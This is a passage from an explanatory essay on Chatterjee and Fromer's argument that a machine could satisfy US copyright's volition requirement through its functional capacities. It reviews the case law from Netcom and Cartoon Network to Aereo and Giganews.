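# Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer on copyright's volition requirement and automated copying

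## What copyright's volition requirement asks

The volition requirement is a rule of United States copyright law about who counts as the maker of an infringing copy. Courts hold a person directly liable only if that person made the copy by a volitional act (also called "volitional conduct"). The Copyright Act does not state the requirement, and the Supreme Court has never adopted it, but lower courts began reading it into the statute in the mid-1990s. In *Volition in Violation of Copyright*, David Nimmer (2019) observes that American courts had decided copyright cases for two centuries without discussing volition before the internet raised the issue. The rule seldom matters when people do their own copying, but it does when a company's machine copies at a customer's command.

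Cablevision, a cable television company, planned a machine of this kind in the 2000s. A subscriber would choose a film and press a button on a remote control, and equipment that Cablevision owned and maintained would record the film on a remote hard drive for later playback. Film studios and television networks sued, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had to decide who would be making the copy. In *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008), it held that the subscriber would, reasoning in part that a system that automatically obeys commands performs no volitional act.

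In *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (2019), Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer argue that a machine could satisfy the volition requirement if it had the right functions. Its provider (the company that builds or runs it) would then be directly liable for the copy, much as an employer is liable for copies that an employee makes at work. Whether the machine met the requirement would depend on what its internal states do, not on whether the machine experiences anything. Copyright is their test case for a wider question, since liability depends on a mental state in many other areas of law. Fromer is at New York University School of Law. Chatterjee was a JD/PhD student in philosophy at the same university when she discussed the essay on the podcast Ipse Dixit, in the episode *Mala Chatterjee on the Role of Volition in Copyright*. She is now an associate professor of law, according to Columbia Law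 School's profile *Mala Chatterjee*.

### Direct, secondary and strict liability

Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives a copyright owner exclusive rights, including the rights to copy the work, to distribute copies and to perform or display it publicly. Someone who does one of these things without permission or a defense such as fair use directly infringes the copyright.

Direct infringement is a strict liability offense, so a person can be liable without knowing of anyone's rights or intending to violate them. Robert Denicola (2016), in *Volition and Copyright Infringement*, borrows the textbook example of a bookstore that is liable for innocently selling a book containing infringing material. The singer Michael Bolton was held liable for subconsciously copying a song the Isley Brothers had recorded decades before.

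Secondary liability is liability for someone else's infringement, and its two main forms are contributory and vicarious. Under the test courts long used, a contributory infringer knew of the infringing activity and induced it, caused it or materially contributed to it. A vicarious infringer had the right and ability to control the direct infringer and received a direct financial benefit from the infringement. So a company that isn't directly liable for what its customers copy may still be secondarily liable for it.

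That second route narrowed on March 25, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for an internet provider whose subscribers had infringed music copyrights (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). A service provider is now contributorily liable only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center. This makes the volition requirement more important. Copyhype's *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026), a critique of the doctrine, argues that judges developed the requirement when copyright owners could fall back on secondary liability, so weakening that fallback is a reason to reexamine the requirement. Seven years earlier, Chatterjee and Fromer already thought direct liability was the more useful route for copyright owners. They found the standards for secondary liability "relatively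 mystifying", and the individual users whom owners could sue instead often cannot pay.

### Volition, intent and knowledge

Strict liability is compatible with a volition requirement because volition, as Chatterjee and Fromer define it, is a very minimal mental state. They follow Michael Moore, a philosopher of criminal law, who defines a volition as the mental state that causes an action and so makes it an action. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a standard summary of American tort law, makes the same distinction. Neither a knee jerk nor a movement in sleep is an act of the person whose body moves. Denicola cites a 1967 Missouri case in which a dozing passenger who grabbed the steering wheel was not liable to the people in the oncoming car.

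Volition in this sense is separate from both intent to infringe and knowledge of infringement. The bookseller had neither but still acted with volition, because the sale was deliberate. Bolton did not know that he was copying, but he wrote his song voluntarily. Denicola's imagined examples of copying without volition are a person whose hand someone else forces down on a photocopier button and a person who clicks a download link during a muscle seizure. He doubts that copyright courts should worry about volition in the ordinary sense until such a defendant appears. Chatterjee and Fromer accordingly describe strict liability as requiring no mental state *beyond* volition.

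### The instance of copying

On this thin definition, Cablevision looks liable because it chose to design the recorder, house the hard drives and offer the service. Denicola argues more generally that service providers deploy their systems by conscious and voluntary choice, so volition in the ordinary sense is already present.

Chatterjee and Fromer accept that providers choose to offer their systems, but answer that courts look for volition later in the causal chain. The provider builds the system and offers it to the public, a user gives a command, and the machine then copies a particular work. Only the last event is the copying, and on their reading the provider can be directly liable only if that event was its own willed action. Cablevision chose to provide a recorder, but it did not, at least through any human on its staff, will the recording of a particular film for a particular subscriber.

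"At the instance of copying" probably doesn't require the choice to occur at the moment the copy is made. Denicola notes that courts readily say a viewer who programs a recorder for nine o'clock on Tuesday has made the copy, although the viewer may be asleep by nine. The earlier choice presumably counts because the viewer chose that particular program, whereas a provider that decides to launch a service has not chosen any particular work to copy.

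Chatterjee and Fromer think the law probably places the requirement so late in the chain for policy reasons. Many copying technologies have valuable lawful uses, and a provider that had to pay for every customer's misuse might not offer them. Perhaps the law should hold a provider responsible as the infringer only if it had a chance to pause over the particular copy and decide whether to go ahead. Denicola puts the same worry in more practical terms. If a provider could be liable for copying a work just because a customer fed it into the system, the provider could avoid liability only by watching all its customers. He thinks the requirement is meant to spare providers that duty.

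This policy has always been open to dispute. In 1995 a Clinton administration working group rejected providers' case for limiting their liability. It reasoned that a provider is better placed than the copyright owner to stop infringement and that, of two relatively innocent parties, the provider should bear the loss. Chatterjee and Fromer have some sympathy for the idea that choosing to provide a copying technology should be enough for liability. But they treat that as a question about whether the requirement is a good one, and they take the requirement as it stands for their argument.

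### Volition as proximate cause

Many judges and scholars think that "volition" in these cases has nothing to do with the mind. The doctrine goes back to a sentence in *Netcom*, a 1995 district court decision, which called for "some element of volition or causation". These judges and scholars start from the words "or causation", which Chatterjee and Fromer replace with an ellipsis when they quote the sentence in their main text.

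The fullest recent statement of this view is Judge Jon Newman's concurrence in the Second Circuit's *BWP Media USA Inc. v. Polyvore, Inc.* (2019). Polyvore ran a website where users clipped images from around the web and arranged them into fashion collages, and a company that licenses celebrity photographs found at least 79 of its pictures there. The three judges agreed to send the case back for more fact-finding, but each wrote a separate opinion. Newman saw no reason to give "volition" a separate meaning. He wrote that courts using the word are asking who caused the infringement, and that "it would be helpful to name the concept for what it is." By causation he meant proximate cause, a cause close enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility for it. A but-for cause, one without which the copy would not exist, is not enough, because that would include the electric utility. Newman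 also quoted the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which had said in 2017 that volition in this context does not really mean an "act of willing or choosing".

Judge John Walker, who had written the *Cartoon Network* opinion, disagreed. To him volition and causation are different concepts. Volition is choosing to do the act that causes the infringement, while proximate cause belongs to the law of negligence, where it deals with risk and foreseeability, and it fits badly with a strict liability tort. He also thought the term notoriously confusing, and saw no need to stretch direct liability to reach providers who encourage infringement when secondary liability exists for that purpose. (In 2019 he could not have known how much of the contributory kind *Cox* would leave.)

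Newman and Copyhype both cite Denicola in support of the causal reading, but he only partly supports it. He agrees that the cases are not about volition in the ordinary sense, but argues that they are not about causation in the ordinary sense either. Proximate cause in tort law connects a wrongful act to the plaintiff's injury, whereas the courts in these cases ask whether the defendant committed the wrongful act at all. Newman quotes this distinction but still uses the word "causation". Denicola proposes that "volition" means a sufficient connection between the owner of a copying system and the specific work copied. If Netflix streamed a film without a license, the subscriber would have selected it and software would have delivered it, but Netflix would surely be liable, because it could have kept the film out of its catalog without policing its customers.

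In footnote 81, Chatterjee and Fromer cite Newman's causal reading and call it "ultimately equivalent" to their own interpretation. On the causal reading, a court asks whether an action of the provider was the proximate cause of the copy. They argue that an action is the provider's, rather than someone else's, because it results from a volitional mental state of the provider "or its machine". A court looking for the proximate cause therefore also has to look for a volition.

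One half of the equivalence looks sound. If a provider wills a particular copy and makes it through its machine, the provider is a proximate cause of that copy. The other half fails, first because it refers to "the" proximate cause, when an event can have several. Copyright law has long accepted this. In 1931 the Supreme Court considered a hotel that relayed an unlicensed radio broadcast to its guests' rooms, and saw no reason why the hotel should not be liable alongside the station. Newman relies on the same principle when he says that a system's operator and its user may be jointly liable. Chatterjee and Fromer do not object to joint liability as such, and say that a customer's liability should not rule out the provider's. But in the footnote they overlook that one of the proximate causes may be the provider's earlier decision to build and offer the system. That decision was a willed action,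 though it was not willed at the instance of copying.

Newman's reading and Chatterjee and Fromer's can give different results when a company runs a crude machine that copies whatever its users point it at, knowing they will mostly point it at protected films. On Newman's reading, a court could find that running the machine was a proximate cause of each copy. He left open something close to this for Polyvore, which might reasonably be found to have known that its users would look for celebrity photographs and that many of those would be under copyright. On Chatterjee and Fromer's reading, the company is not directly liable, because the machine is too simple to have willed anything and the company's own choice came too early. The two readings would coincide if offering a system were always too remote from the copy to be its proximate cause. The parties in these cases dispute whether it is.

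The second difficulty is that people often cause things through machines and other mindless instruments, and nobody looks for a mental state in the instrument. Denicola points to the law of electronic contracts, which binds a company to deals that its software makes without human review. According to the official comment on the model statute, the user of a tool is responsible for its results "since the tool has no independent volition of its own". In *Cartoon Network*, by contrast, the machine's lack of volition was a reason not to hold its owner responsible.

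Footnote 81 is therefore much more important than its placement suggests, though Chatterjee and Fromer do not draw this conclusion. Their question about what a machine must be able to do before it has volition arises only if "volition" refers to a mental state. A court that followed Newman or the Ninth Circuit could hold the provider of a very simple machine directly liable for its output, or excuse the provider of a very sophisticated one, without asking whether either machine had anything like a will.

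## How courts treated automated copying, from Netcom to Aereo

In *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.* (1908), the Supreme Court considered player piano rolls, which are rolls of paper with holes that make the piano play a tune. The Court held that a company selling these rolls had not copied the songs, because a copy had to be in a form that people could see and read. Congress undid the result a year later by giving owners of musical works control over mechanical reproductions, though manufacturers could still make them under a compulsory license. In 1976 it widened the definition of "copies" to cover objects that people can read only with the help of a machine. Chatterjee and Fromer treat *White-Smith* as an early case of the law drawing a line between humans and machines. The line that matters in the volition cases is different, though, because the justices in *White-Smith*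 were deciding what counts as a copy, not who had made one.

### Netcom and the Usenet servers

The volition requirement grew out of a dispute over posts to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that ran on many connected servers. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, posted parts of the writings of Scientology's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to a group about Scientology. He dialed into a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home for about 500 paying users. The board reached the internet through Netcom, one of the largest access providers in the country. Klemesrud's computer stored each message for three days. Netcom's software automatically copied each message onto Netcom's server, which kept it for eleven days and passed it to neighboring servers, and within hours it was on Usenet sites everywhere.

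The organizations that held Hubbard's copyrights sued Netcom and Klemesrud as well as Erlich. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services, Inc.* (1995), Judge Whyte accepted that the servers had made copies but held that Netcom was not directly liable for them. He compared Netcom to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it. He saw no need to read the Copyright Act as making automatic forwarding enough for liability, since the operator of every Usenet server that carried Erlich's message would then be liable. Even under strict liability, he wrote, there should still be "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when someone else merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy.

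Chatterjee and Fromer, who quote this sentence without "or causation", read Whyte as strongly suggesting that a machine cannot have the volition needed to infringe on its provider's behalf. The shortened sentence does seem to require a mental state that Netcom's servers lacked, but in the full sentence causation is an alternative, and most of Whyte's reasoning is about causation. He wrote that Netcom had not "caused the copying" just because its system incidentally made temporary copies. He found "the same problem of causation" in the claim that Netcom had distributed and displayed the works, since Erlich could have posted through countless other providers with the same result. The word "volition" appears only once in the main text of his discussion of direct infringement.

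A few paragraphs earlier, Whyte had also written that direct infringement "does not require intent or any particular state of mind". Chatterjee and Fromer could reply that he meant any state of mind beyond volition, but the remark would still be odd from a judge who was about to introduce a mental requirement.

Their reading has some support. Whyte stressed that Netcom's system could run "without any human intervention", and he contrasted it with a 1993 case in which a repair company's employee had switched on a customer's computer and so loaded copyrighted software into its memory. In its appeal brief in the later litigation over its remote recorder, Cablevision argued that *Netcom* requires human conduct. But Whyte distinguished the repair company because it had initiated the copying and Netcom had not. In his photocopier comparison, the customer is the infringer because the customer uses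 the machine, whether or not a photocopier could have a will. The opinion never discusses machine minds, so it probably takes no view on them.

Whyte considered whether Netcom could have screened its traffic. Netcom admitted that it might be able to reprogram its system to catch particular words or people, and there was evidence that it had suspended subscribers' accounts more than a thousand times. He treated this as relevant to vicarious liability, which depends partly on the provider's ability to control its users. That claim failed anyway, because Netcom charged a fixed fee and earned nothing extra from infringement. The copyright owners' warning letter mattered only to contributory liability, and Whyte allowed that claim to continue for postings after the letter arrived. Neither the letter nor the ability to screen affected the question of who made the copies.

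### CoStar and the employee's glance

LoopNet, a website for commercial real estate listings, had an employee review each photograph that a subscriber uploaded. The employee looked at it for a few seconds to check that it showed commercial property and carried no obvious sign, such as a copyright notice, that it belonged to someone else. If it passed, the employee clicked a button marked "accept" and the photograph appeared with the listing. By September 2001, CoStar, which sold a database of property information, had found more than 300 of its own photographs on the site.

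In *CoStar Group, Inc. v. LoopNet, Inc.* (2004), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and nearby states, held that LoopNet was not directly liable. Judge Niemeyer adopted Whyte's rule and required conduct with a "sufficiently close and causal" connection to the copying. He agreed that LoopNet engaged in volitional conduct when its employees blocked photographs, but he thought that blocking was not copying and that the employees' glance at each photograph was too cursory to make LoopNet the copier of those that got through. He compared the employee to a guard posted by a copy machine's owner to turn away customers with obviously copyrighted works. In a dissent that Copyhype quotes, Judge Gregory objected that the majority was giving online infringers far more protection than they would have in print.

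CoStar had also argued that *Netcom* was obsolete because Congress had created safe harbors in 1998. These protect internet providers from liability if they meet certain conditions, such as responding promptly to notices of infringement. CoStar said that a provider outside the safe harbors should face ordinary strict liability. Niemeyer answered that Congress had meant the safe harbors as minimum protection and had left courts free to keep deciding who infringes in the first place. The decision turned a rule that a trial judge had devised for Usenet into a general reading of the copyright statute.

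Chatterjee and Fromer put *CoStar* in a footnote, where they report that the court found no volition and say that it "muddied the volition waters". The case is a bigger problem for them than that, because they describe courts as treating humans as always having volition and machines as lacking it. In *CoStar*, an employee looked at the particular photograph, could have rejected it and chose to let it through, yet the provider still wasn't the copier. Judge Niemeyer was asking what the employee's volition was directed at. That question matters for the test Chatterjee and Fromer go on to suggest, which depends on a machine's ability to evaluate a work and decline to copy it.

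### Cablevision's remote recorder

Their best evidence is *Cartoon Network*, the case about Cablevision's remote recorder. Cablevision planned to split the single stream of programming it sent to subscribers into two. One stream would go straight to viewers as before. The other would pass through a device that held at most 1.2 seconds of programming at a time, then into a server whose first buffer held a tenth of a second. The server would check whether any customer had asked to record the program in the buffer. If so, the data would move to that customer's section of a hard disk. Otherwise, new data would overwrite the old data.

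The studios and networks claimed that the buffering, the copies on the hard disks and the transmission of those copies when customers played them back would each infringe. The Second Circuit discussed volition only for the copies on the hard disks.

Nobody disputed that Cablevision, rather than its customers, was taking the programs and storing them piece by piece, since the buffers would fill whether or not anyone wanted a recording. The court rejected the buffering claim because the Copyright Act counts something as a copy only if it lasts "for a period of more than transitory duration", and 1.2 seconds was too short. Yet the buffering was just as automatic as the recording. If courts thought that an automatic system could never act for its owner, that would have been a simpler reason to reject the claim. The court did not rule on who did the storing, because the parties agreed on that,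 but it readily described Cablevision as doing it.

The court identified "only two instances of volitional conduct" behind the copies on the hard disks: Cablevision's in designing, housing and maintaining the system, and the customer's in ordering a copy of a specific program. It therefore accepted that Cablevision had acted volitionally, but still had to decide whose act had made the copy. It reasoned from the home videocassette recorder, where the person who presses the button makes the recording, not the machine's manufacturer or owner. A customer with a remote recorder seemed to the judges to be in much the same position.

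The trial judge, Denny Chin, had compared Cablevision to a copy shop that makes course packs for professors and is directly liable for them. The Second Circuit rejected the comparison in the passage on which Chatterjee and Fromer rely most. It reasoned that a copy shop's customer makes a request to an employee, who volitionally operates the machine, while Cablevision's customer deals only with a machine, which "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct". The court thought Cablevision was more like a shopkeeper who charges customers to use a photocopier on the premises.

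Chatterjee and Fromer say that the court "seemed to state categorically" that machines, at least as of 2008, always lack the necessary volition. The sentence about obeying commands can be read that way, or as a description of the recorder and similar systems. The rest of the opinion is harder to reconcile with a categorical rule, because the judges considered how much control Cablevision had over what its customers could record. They would have had little reason to do so if automation alone settled who made the copy. Cablevision chose the channels but not the programs on them. The judges thought this brought it closer to the copying than an internet provider or a copy shop, but not close enough to make it the copier. They contrasted this with Cablevision's video-on-demand service, for which it picked the individual programs.

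The Second Circuit also declined to decide whether a party's contribution to a copy could be "so great that it warrants holding that party directly liable", even though someone else had made the copy. It held only that Cablevision's contribution was not enough on these facts. This open question, which Chatterjee and Fromer leave out of their main account of the case, is about what the provider contributes, so it doesn't contradict the claim that the machine itself has no volition. But it means that a provider could perhaps be directly liable for a copy made by a machine with no volition, whereas Chatterjee and Fromer treat machine volition as the way to hold providers liable.

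The judges were more comfortable with a narrow rule because they thought contributory liability stood "ready to provide adequate protection" for copyright owners. The plaintiffs had given up that theory and sued only for direct infringement, and Cablevision had waived any fair use defense. The dispute therefore depended on who made the copies, which is partly why the opinion became so important for the doctrine.

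### Search engines

Courts have not always asked about volition when a machine copies. Search engines copy online works to index them, and Chatterjee and Fromer point out that judges in these cases skipped the volition requirement. They found a prima facie case of infringement, meaning that the operator would be liable unless it had a defense, and then excused the copying as fair use. In 2007, for example, the Ninth Circuit found a prima facie case of direct infringement by Google over thumbnail images because Google controlled their storage and communication, according to *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Giganews, Inc.* (2017), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

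Chatterjee and Fromer find the courts inconsistent because some denied that machines could infringe on their providers' behalf while others assumed it without analysis. The cases suggest a simpler explanation, though the judges did not spell it out. A search engine copies a page before anyone searches for it. No customer has selected the page or ordered the copy, so the company is the only plausible copier. The Second Circuit wrote in *Cartoon Network* that *Netcom* applies when there is "a dispute as to the author" of the copying. With search engines there was usually no such dispute, just as there was none over Cablevision's buffers. If this is right, courts had already been holding companies responsible for fully automatic copying, and volition became an issue only when a customer was also involved.

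### Aereo's antennas and Scalia's selection test

Aereo sold its subscribers broadcast television over the internet, almost live. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a central warehouse. When a subscriber chose a program on Aereo's website, a server assigned one antenna to that subscriber alone and tuned it to the broadcast. The system converted the signal, saved it in a folder reserved for the subscriber and began streaming from the folder a few seconds later. Two people watching the same program used two antennas and two saved copies.

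Another part of *Cartoon Network* explains this wasteful-looking design. The performance right covers only public performances, and the Second Circuit had held that Cablevision's playback was not public because each transmission came from one subscriber's own copy and could reach only that subscriber. The court later ruled for Aereo on the same reasoning.

In Aereo, the Supreme Court had to decide who performs a program, not who makes a copy when a customer orders one. Aereo's system plainly made copies, but the broadcasters had sought a preliminary injunction only on their claim that Aereo publicly performed their programs when subscribers watched them nearly live. Their copying claim was still pending in the lower courts. The Second Circuit had already warned that the answer for copying might not apply to performance, which the statute defines separately.

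In 2014 the Court ruled 6–3 against Aereo. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, relied on the history of cable television. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that community antenna systems, the forerunners of cable, did not perform the broadcasts they relayed, and in 1976 Congress amended the Copyright Act largely to reverse those decisions. Breyer thought Aereo was so similar to those systems that it performed too. Aereo objected that its equipment did nothing until a subscriber clicked. Breyer answered that viewers in the 1960s had also chosen their programs, by turning a knob, and that neither subscribers nor broadcasters would notice the difference. He also held that Aereo performed publicly, because it could transmit the same program to the public through many separate transmissions.

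Chatterjee and Fromer are right that the Aereo majority never mentions volition, but they are less fair in presenting the decision alongside cases that assumed infringement "without analysis". Breyer spent a whole part of his opinion on whether Aereo or only its subscribers performed, which is the question the volition requirement is supposed to answer. He answered it from the history of the statute. He did not rule out the lower courts' approach. With other kinds of services, he wrote, the user's part in operating the equipment and selecting the content "may well bear on" whether the provider performs. The justices also knew about the alternative. A lawyer in the case noted in a comment on Project DISCO, a technology policy site, that several outside briefs had urged the Court to start by identifying the volitional actor.

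Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in Aereo, wrote that a defendant is directly liable only for volitional conduct that violates the Copyright Act, and that the conduct must be directed at the plaintiff's copyrighted material. He thought this usually depends on who selects the content. A copy shop is not directly liable because its customers decide what to copy. Netflix also responds automatically to its customers' requests, but it chooses the films on offer, and Scalia counted that choice as a volitional act. He placed Aereo in neither category and compared it to "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card", since subscribers could use its antennas to get whatever was on the air. He concluded that Aereo did not perform because it did not choose the content, but added that it might well be secondarily liable, or directly liable for copying.

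Scalia accepted that Aereo's operation of its system was "a volitional act and a but-for cause" of the performances. But like the Second Circuit, he thought a willed act by the provider was not enough if it was not directed at particular works. His Netflix example also fits poorly with Chatterjee and Fromer's view that the law requires volition at the instance of copying. Netflix has chosen the film, but it hasn't decided on a particular showing to a particular customer. The relevant choice is one that its staff made earlier, so a court applying Scalia's test would have no reason to ask whether the software that delivers the film could have refused.

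Scalia's *Aereo* dissent is more helpful to Chatterjee and Fromer where it borrows *CoStar*'s description of a provider's system as "totally indifferent to the material's content". A machine that examined each work before copying it would not be indifferent in that way, and a court might treat its provider differently. But LoopNet won in *CoStar* even though its employees were not wholly indifferent to content.

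### The requirement after Aereo

Copyright owners soon argued that the majority's silence had ended the volition requirement, but the appeals courts disagreed. In 2016 the Second Circuit called volitional conduct "an important element of direct liability" in *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes*, and repeated the statement in *Polyvore* three years later. Copyhype reports that the Fifth Circuit, in *BWP Media v. T & S Software Associates* (2017), and the Ninth Circuit both took the Supreme Court's silence as acceptance of the rule. Copyhype finds it surprising that lower courts have followed the *Aereo* dissent more than the majority. It is less surprising if Breyer was, as he said, deciding a case about something very like cable television.

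The doctrine returned to Usenet in the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017). Perfect 10, which owned the rights to tens of thousands of adult images, sued Giganews, which sold access to Usenet servers. The court staff's summary describes the required element as causation, "also referred to as 'volitional conduct'". Giganews did not meet it, because the evidence showed only that it passively stored material at users' direction. EFF, a digital rights group that welcomed the ruling, notes that the court rejected Perfect 10's argument that *Aereo* had implicitly repealed the rule. Chatterjee and Fromer correctly cite the decision as proof that the volition requirement survived, but it survived as a requirement of causation.

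The Second Circuit later moved toward a cruder version of the volition requirement. In *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022), it held that a defendant who had built an online system was not directly liable because he was not the person who "actually pressed the button", a phrase drawn from the passage about videocassette recorders in *Cartoon Network*. In *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, Clarida (2025) criticizes this as a dangerous oversimplification and argues for proximate cause instead. He doesn't expect the change to make system builders liable very often, because he thinks a user's independent act will typically break the chain of causation between the builder and the copy. But he thinks it may have advantages in cases about AI, where something other than a person may press the button.

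## Why a machine's volition might not need consciousness

Chatterjee and Fromer treat volition as a mental state, whereas some courts treat it as causation. Chatterjee and Fromer therefore have to explain how a machine could have such a state, and they use a distinction from the philosophy of mind to do so.

### Conscious and functional properties

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that mental states have two kinds of properties. Pain, his example, feels unpleasant. Damage to the body typically causes it, and it typically makes people say "ow" and pull away. Chatterjee and Fromer call the feeling a conscious property of pain and the pattern of causes and effects a functional property. A thermometer detects heat, as a person does, but presumably feels nothing. Chalmers thinks one can conceive of a being whose states do everything that human mental states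 do, but who has no experience.

Volition likewise has an experiential part and a functional part. When a clerk decides to press the button on a photocopier, the clerk may feel something in deciding, and the decision also makes the clerk's finger move.

John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, shows how something might function like a mind without having a mind's experience. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following English rules about the shapes of the symbols. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, but he grants that a program could give the same answers. Chatterjee and Fromer therefore count even Searle among those who think a machine could match the functions of a mind.

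Searle's argument was about understanding. Chatterjee and Fromer explain in a footnote that they follow other philosophers in treating it as an argument about consciousness, and that this choice doesn't affect their thesis. In another footnote, they leave intentionality, a mental state's property of being *about* something, for future work. That omission may matter more than they suggest, because courts have asked whether a provider's volition was directed at a particular work, and a mental state directed at a work is about that work.

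### The argument from copyright's aims

Courts have rarely had to choose between conscious and functional properties, because the two typically occur together in people. Chatterjee and Fromer argue that the choice should depend on the purpose of the particular area of law.

The dominant American view of copyright is economic. Authors might not put time and money into new works if others could copy them cheaply, so the law gives authors exclusive rights for a limited time and lets them recover damages from infringers. Chatterjee and Fromer say that if liability exists to create the right incentives, it isn't clear why the one held responsible has to be conscious, as long as it responds to incentives in the right way.

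The incentive view is a little loose about who responds to liability. The machine's provider pays the damages, and can change the machine, buy licenses or close the service. The threat of liability would affect the provider in the same way if the machine were a plain photocopier. So the incentive view gives an equally good reason not to require functional volition in the machine as not to require consciousness. Chatterjee and Fromer avoid rejecting functional volition too only because they take the volition requirement as given.

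Chatterjee and Fromer find more support in the rule on subconscious copying. Judge Learned Hand explained in 1924 that a composer who unknowingly reuses someone else's tune still infringes, and that it is no excuse that "his memory has played him a trick." Michael Bolton lost his case under the same rule. They ask why infringement should require any awareness, "even awareness of action," if it doesn't require awareness of infringing.

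Chatterjee and Fromer concede that "subconscious" has a different meaning in the rule on subconscious copying. Bolton was awake and having experiences while he wrote his song, and just didn't know he was copying. The rule is weak evidence because it only extends strict liability to one more kind of ignorance in a conscious defendant. The rule about movements in sleep doesn't help either side, because a sleeper who knocks over a lamp has neither the experience of choosing nor anything that functions as a choice.

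Chatterjee and Fromer give two replies to the objection that legal responsibility should follow moral responsibility and that only a conscious being can be morally responsible. First, they doubt that moral responsibility requires consciousness, since a machine with all the functional properties of a human could do something equivalent to weighing right and wrong and then act on the result. Second, they say the claim is beside the point, because holding a company responsible for its machine treats the company, not the machine, as the responsible party. The second reply is much better because it requires no theory of moral agency and matches how the law treats employers, who can be liable for an employee's copying even if the employee is blameless.

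Chatterjee and Fromer conclude that the volition requirement "may not demand consciousness", and they see no reason to rule out every nonconscious machine in advance. Their argument supports this conclusion, but it doesn't yet show that any machine has volition. That depends on which functions volition is taken to require.

### Two candidate capacities

Chatterjee and Fromer look for the relevant functions by considering an employee who makes copies on request. The employer is liable for the copies, though making them uses only a fraction of the employee's mind. They suggest that the fraction that matters may be the capacity to evaluate whether the material is likely to be the kind of thing copyright covers, and to decline to copy it for that reason. A basic photocopier lacks this capacity because it copies whatever is on the glass when someone presses the button. In 2019, they thought a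 more sophisticated computer could have it, and gave the examples of bots that fetch songs and software that learns from existing art to make new art.

This capacity is modest partly because it doesn't include answering the hard questions. Copyright covers nearly every recent song, photograph and article, so a machine that did not copy any copyrighted work would be useless. It would need to determine whether the customer has permission. Chatterjee and Fromer mention in a footnote that the scholars Sonia Katyal and Jason Schultz consider this difficult for software, along with determining which parts of a work are original enough to protect.

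The more demanding candidate is the capacity to judge whether a copy is likely to be fair use. Under the statute, courts must consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken and the effect on its market. Chatterjee and Fromer rely on the legal scholar Dan Burk, who argued in 2019 that it is difficult, if not impossible, to write algorithms that decide such questions properly. People would have to build their judgments into the system beforehand, such as a model of the market for the work, or evaluate its output afterwards. Chatterjee and Fromer concluded that if the law requires this capacity, a functionally volitional machine "remains far off". That estimate now looks dated because chatbots can work through the fair use factors for a particular copy, though this does not settle Burk's doubt about whether a machine could judge them well.

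Chatterjee and Fromer say that they don't aim to settle which capacity is the right one. Their own comparison with the employee counts against the demanding candidate, because a copy-shop clerk can rarely judge fair use, and the shop's liability has never depended on the clerk's skill at it. Judges find it hard too, and Chatterjee (2022), in *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons*, describes courts using different tests for whether a new work transforms an old one enough to count as fair use.

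Even the modest capacity seems to go beyond volition as Chatterjee and Fromer define it, which is just the mental state that causes an action. A clerk who copies a book in a language he can't read, without knowing whether it is a modern novel or a medieval chronicle, still copies it willingly. A bookseller who innocently sells an infringing book is in a similar position. Neither could have declined on copyright grounds, yet strict liability applies to both. Chatterjee and Fromer add the capacity because they take the requirement's purpose to be giving the actor an opportunity to pause and evaluate. But they offered that purpose only as a plausible one, and most of their test now depends on it.

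### An internet staffed by people

Chatterjee and Fromer use a thought experiment to show that courts may be treating people and machines differently without good reason. They imagine an inefficient internet in which a person does the job of each computer, copying whatever arrives and passing it on toward its destination. They say that *Cartoon Network*'s contrast between an employee and a system implies that this internet would have volition at every point while the real one has none, even though the two are functionally identical "by stipulation".

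The human copyists could refuse, however. A person copying Dennis Erlich's Usenet post by hand might recognize L. Ron Hubbard's prose and stop, which Netcom's software could not do. The human and automated internets would deliver the same messages as long as everyone obeyed, but under Chatterjee and Fromer's test, the function that matters is the ability to evaluate a message and decline to copy it, and only the human internet has it. A court that treated the two differently would be applying their test correctly.

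Chatterjee and Fromer could change the stipulation so that the copyists receive long strings of digits and must pass them on too quickly to work out what the digits encode. The copyists then can't evaluate a work any better than a server can, so the two internets are alike in the relevant respect. But the copyists now lack functional volition, even though they are conscious and make every copy on purpose. Chatterjee and Fromer would have to give up the idea that a human copyist always has volition, which might not be a great loss. If it seems wrong to call the digit copyists infringers, that is a better reason than the Bolton case gives to think that consciousness isn't what matters.

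Some courts would probably also not find volition throughout the human internet, since the court in *CoStar* did not treat the company as the copier even though an employee reviewed each photograph.

### The copier who never had a chance to decline

Subconscious copying causes a second difficulty. Bolton could have paused to evaluate whether to write the song, but not whether to copy the Isley Brothers, because he didn't know he was copying them. If he was rightly liable, the volition requirement seems to protect something other than the opportunity to decline.

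In an abstract for an early version of the essay, Chatterjee and Fromer say that a machine needs only the capacity to evaluate an operation before completing it, "even if it does not actually exercise this capacity." This could make Bolton's case consistent with the test, since he presumably had the general capacity to recognize a famous song and avoid copying it, even though he once failed to do so. But a general capacity that someone could not have used on this occasion is not an opportunity to pause, so the policy reason for the requirement would no longer explain the test. A machine that usually recognizes protected songs would also have volition even when it copied one that it had no way of recognizing.

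In the published essay, Chatterjee and Fromer admit that they are inclined to wonder whether courts should abandon the rule on subconscious copying. They say this doubt is about whether the law is good, not whether machines could satisfy it as it stands. That is fair, but the rule is one of their main pieces of evidence about the law's purpose. Chatterjee later went further in her own 2022 article, which lists subconscious copying among the doctrines that courts might have to revise under a different theory of copyright to help protect people who create independently.

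### If copyright is not about incentives

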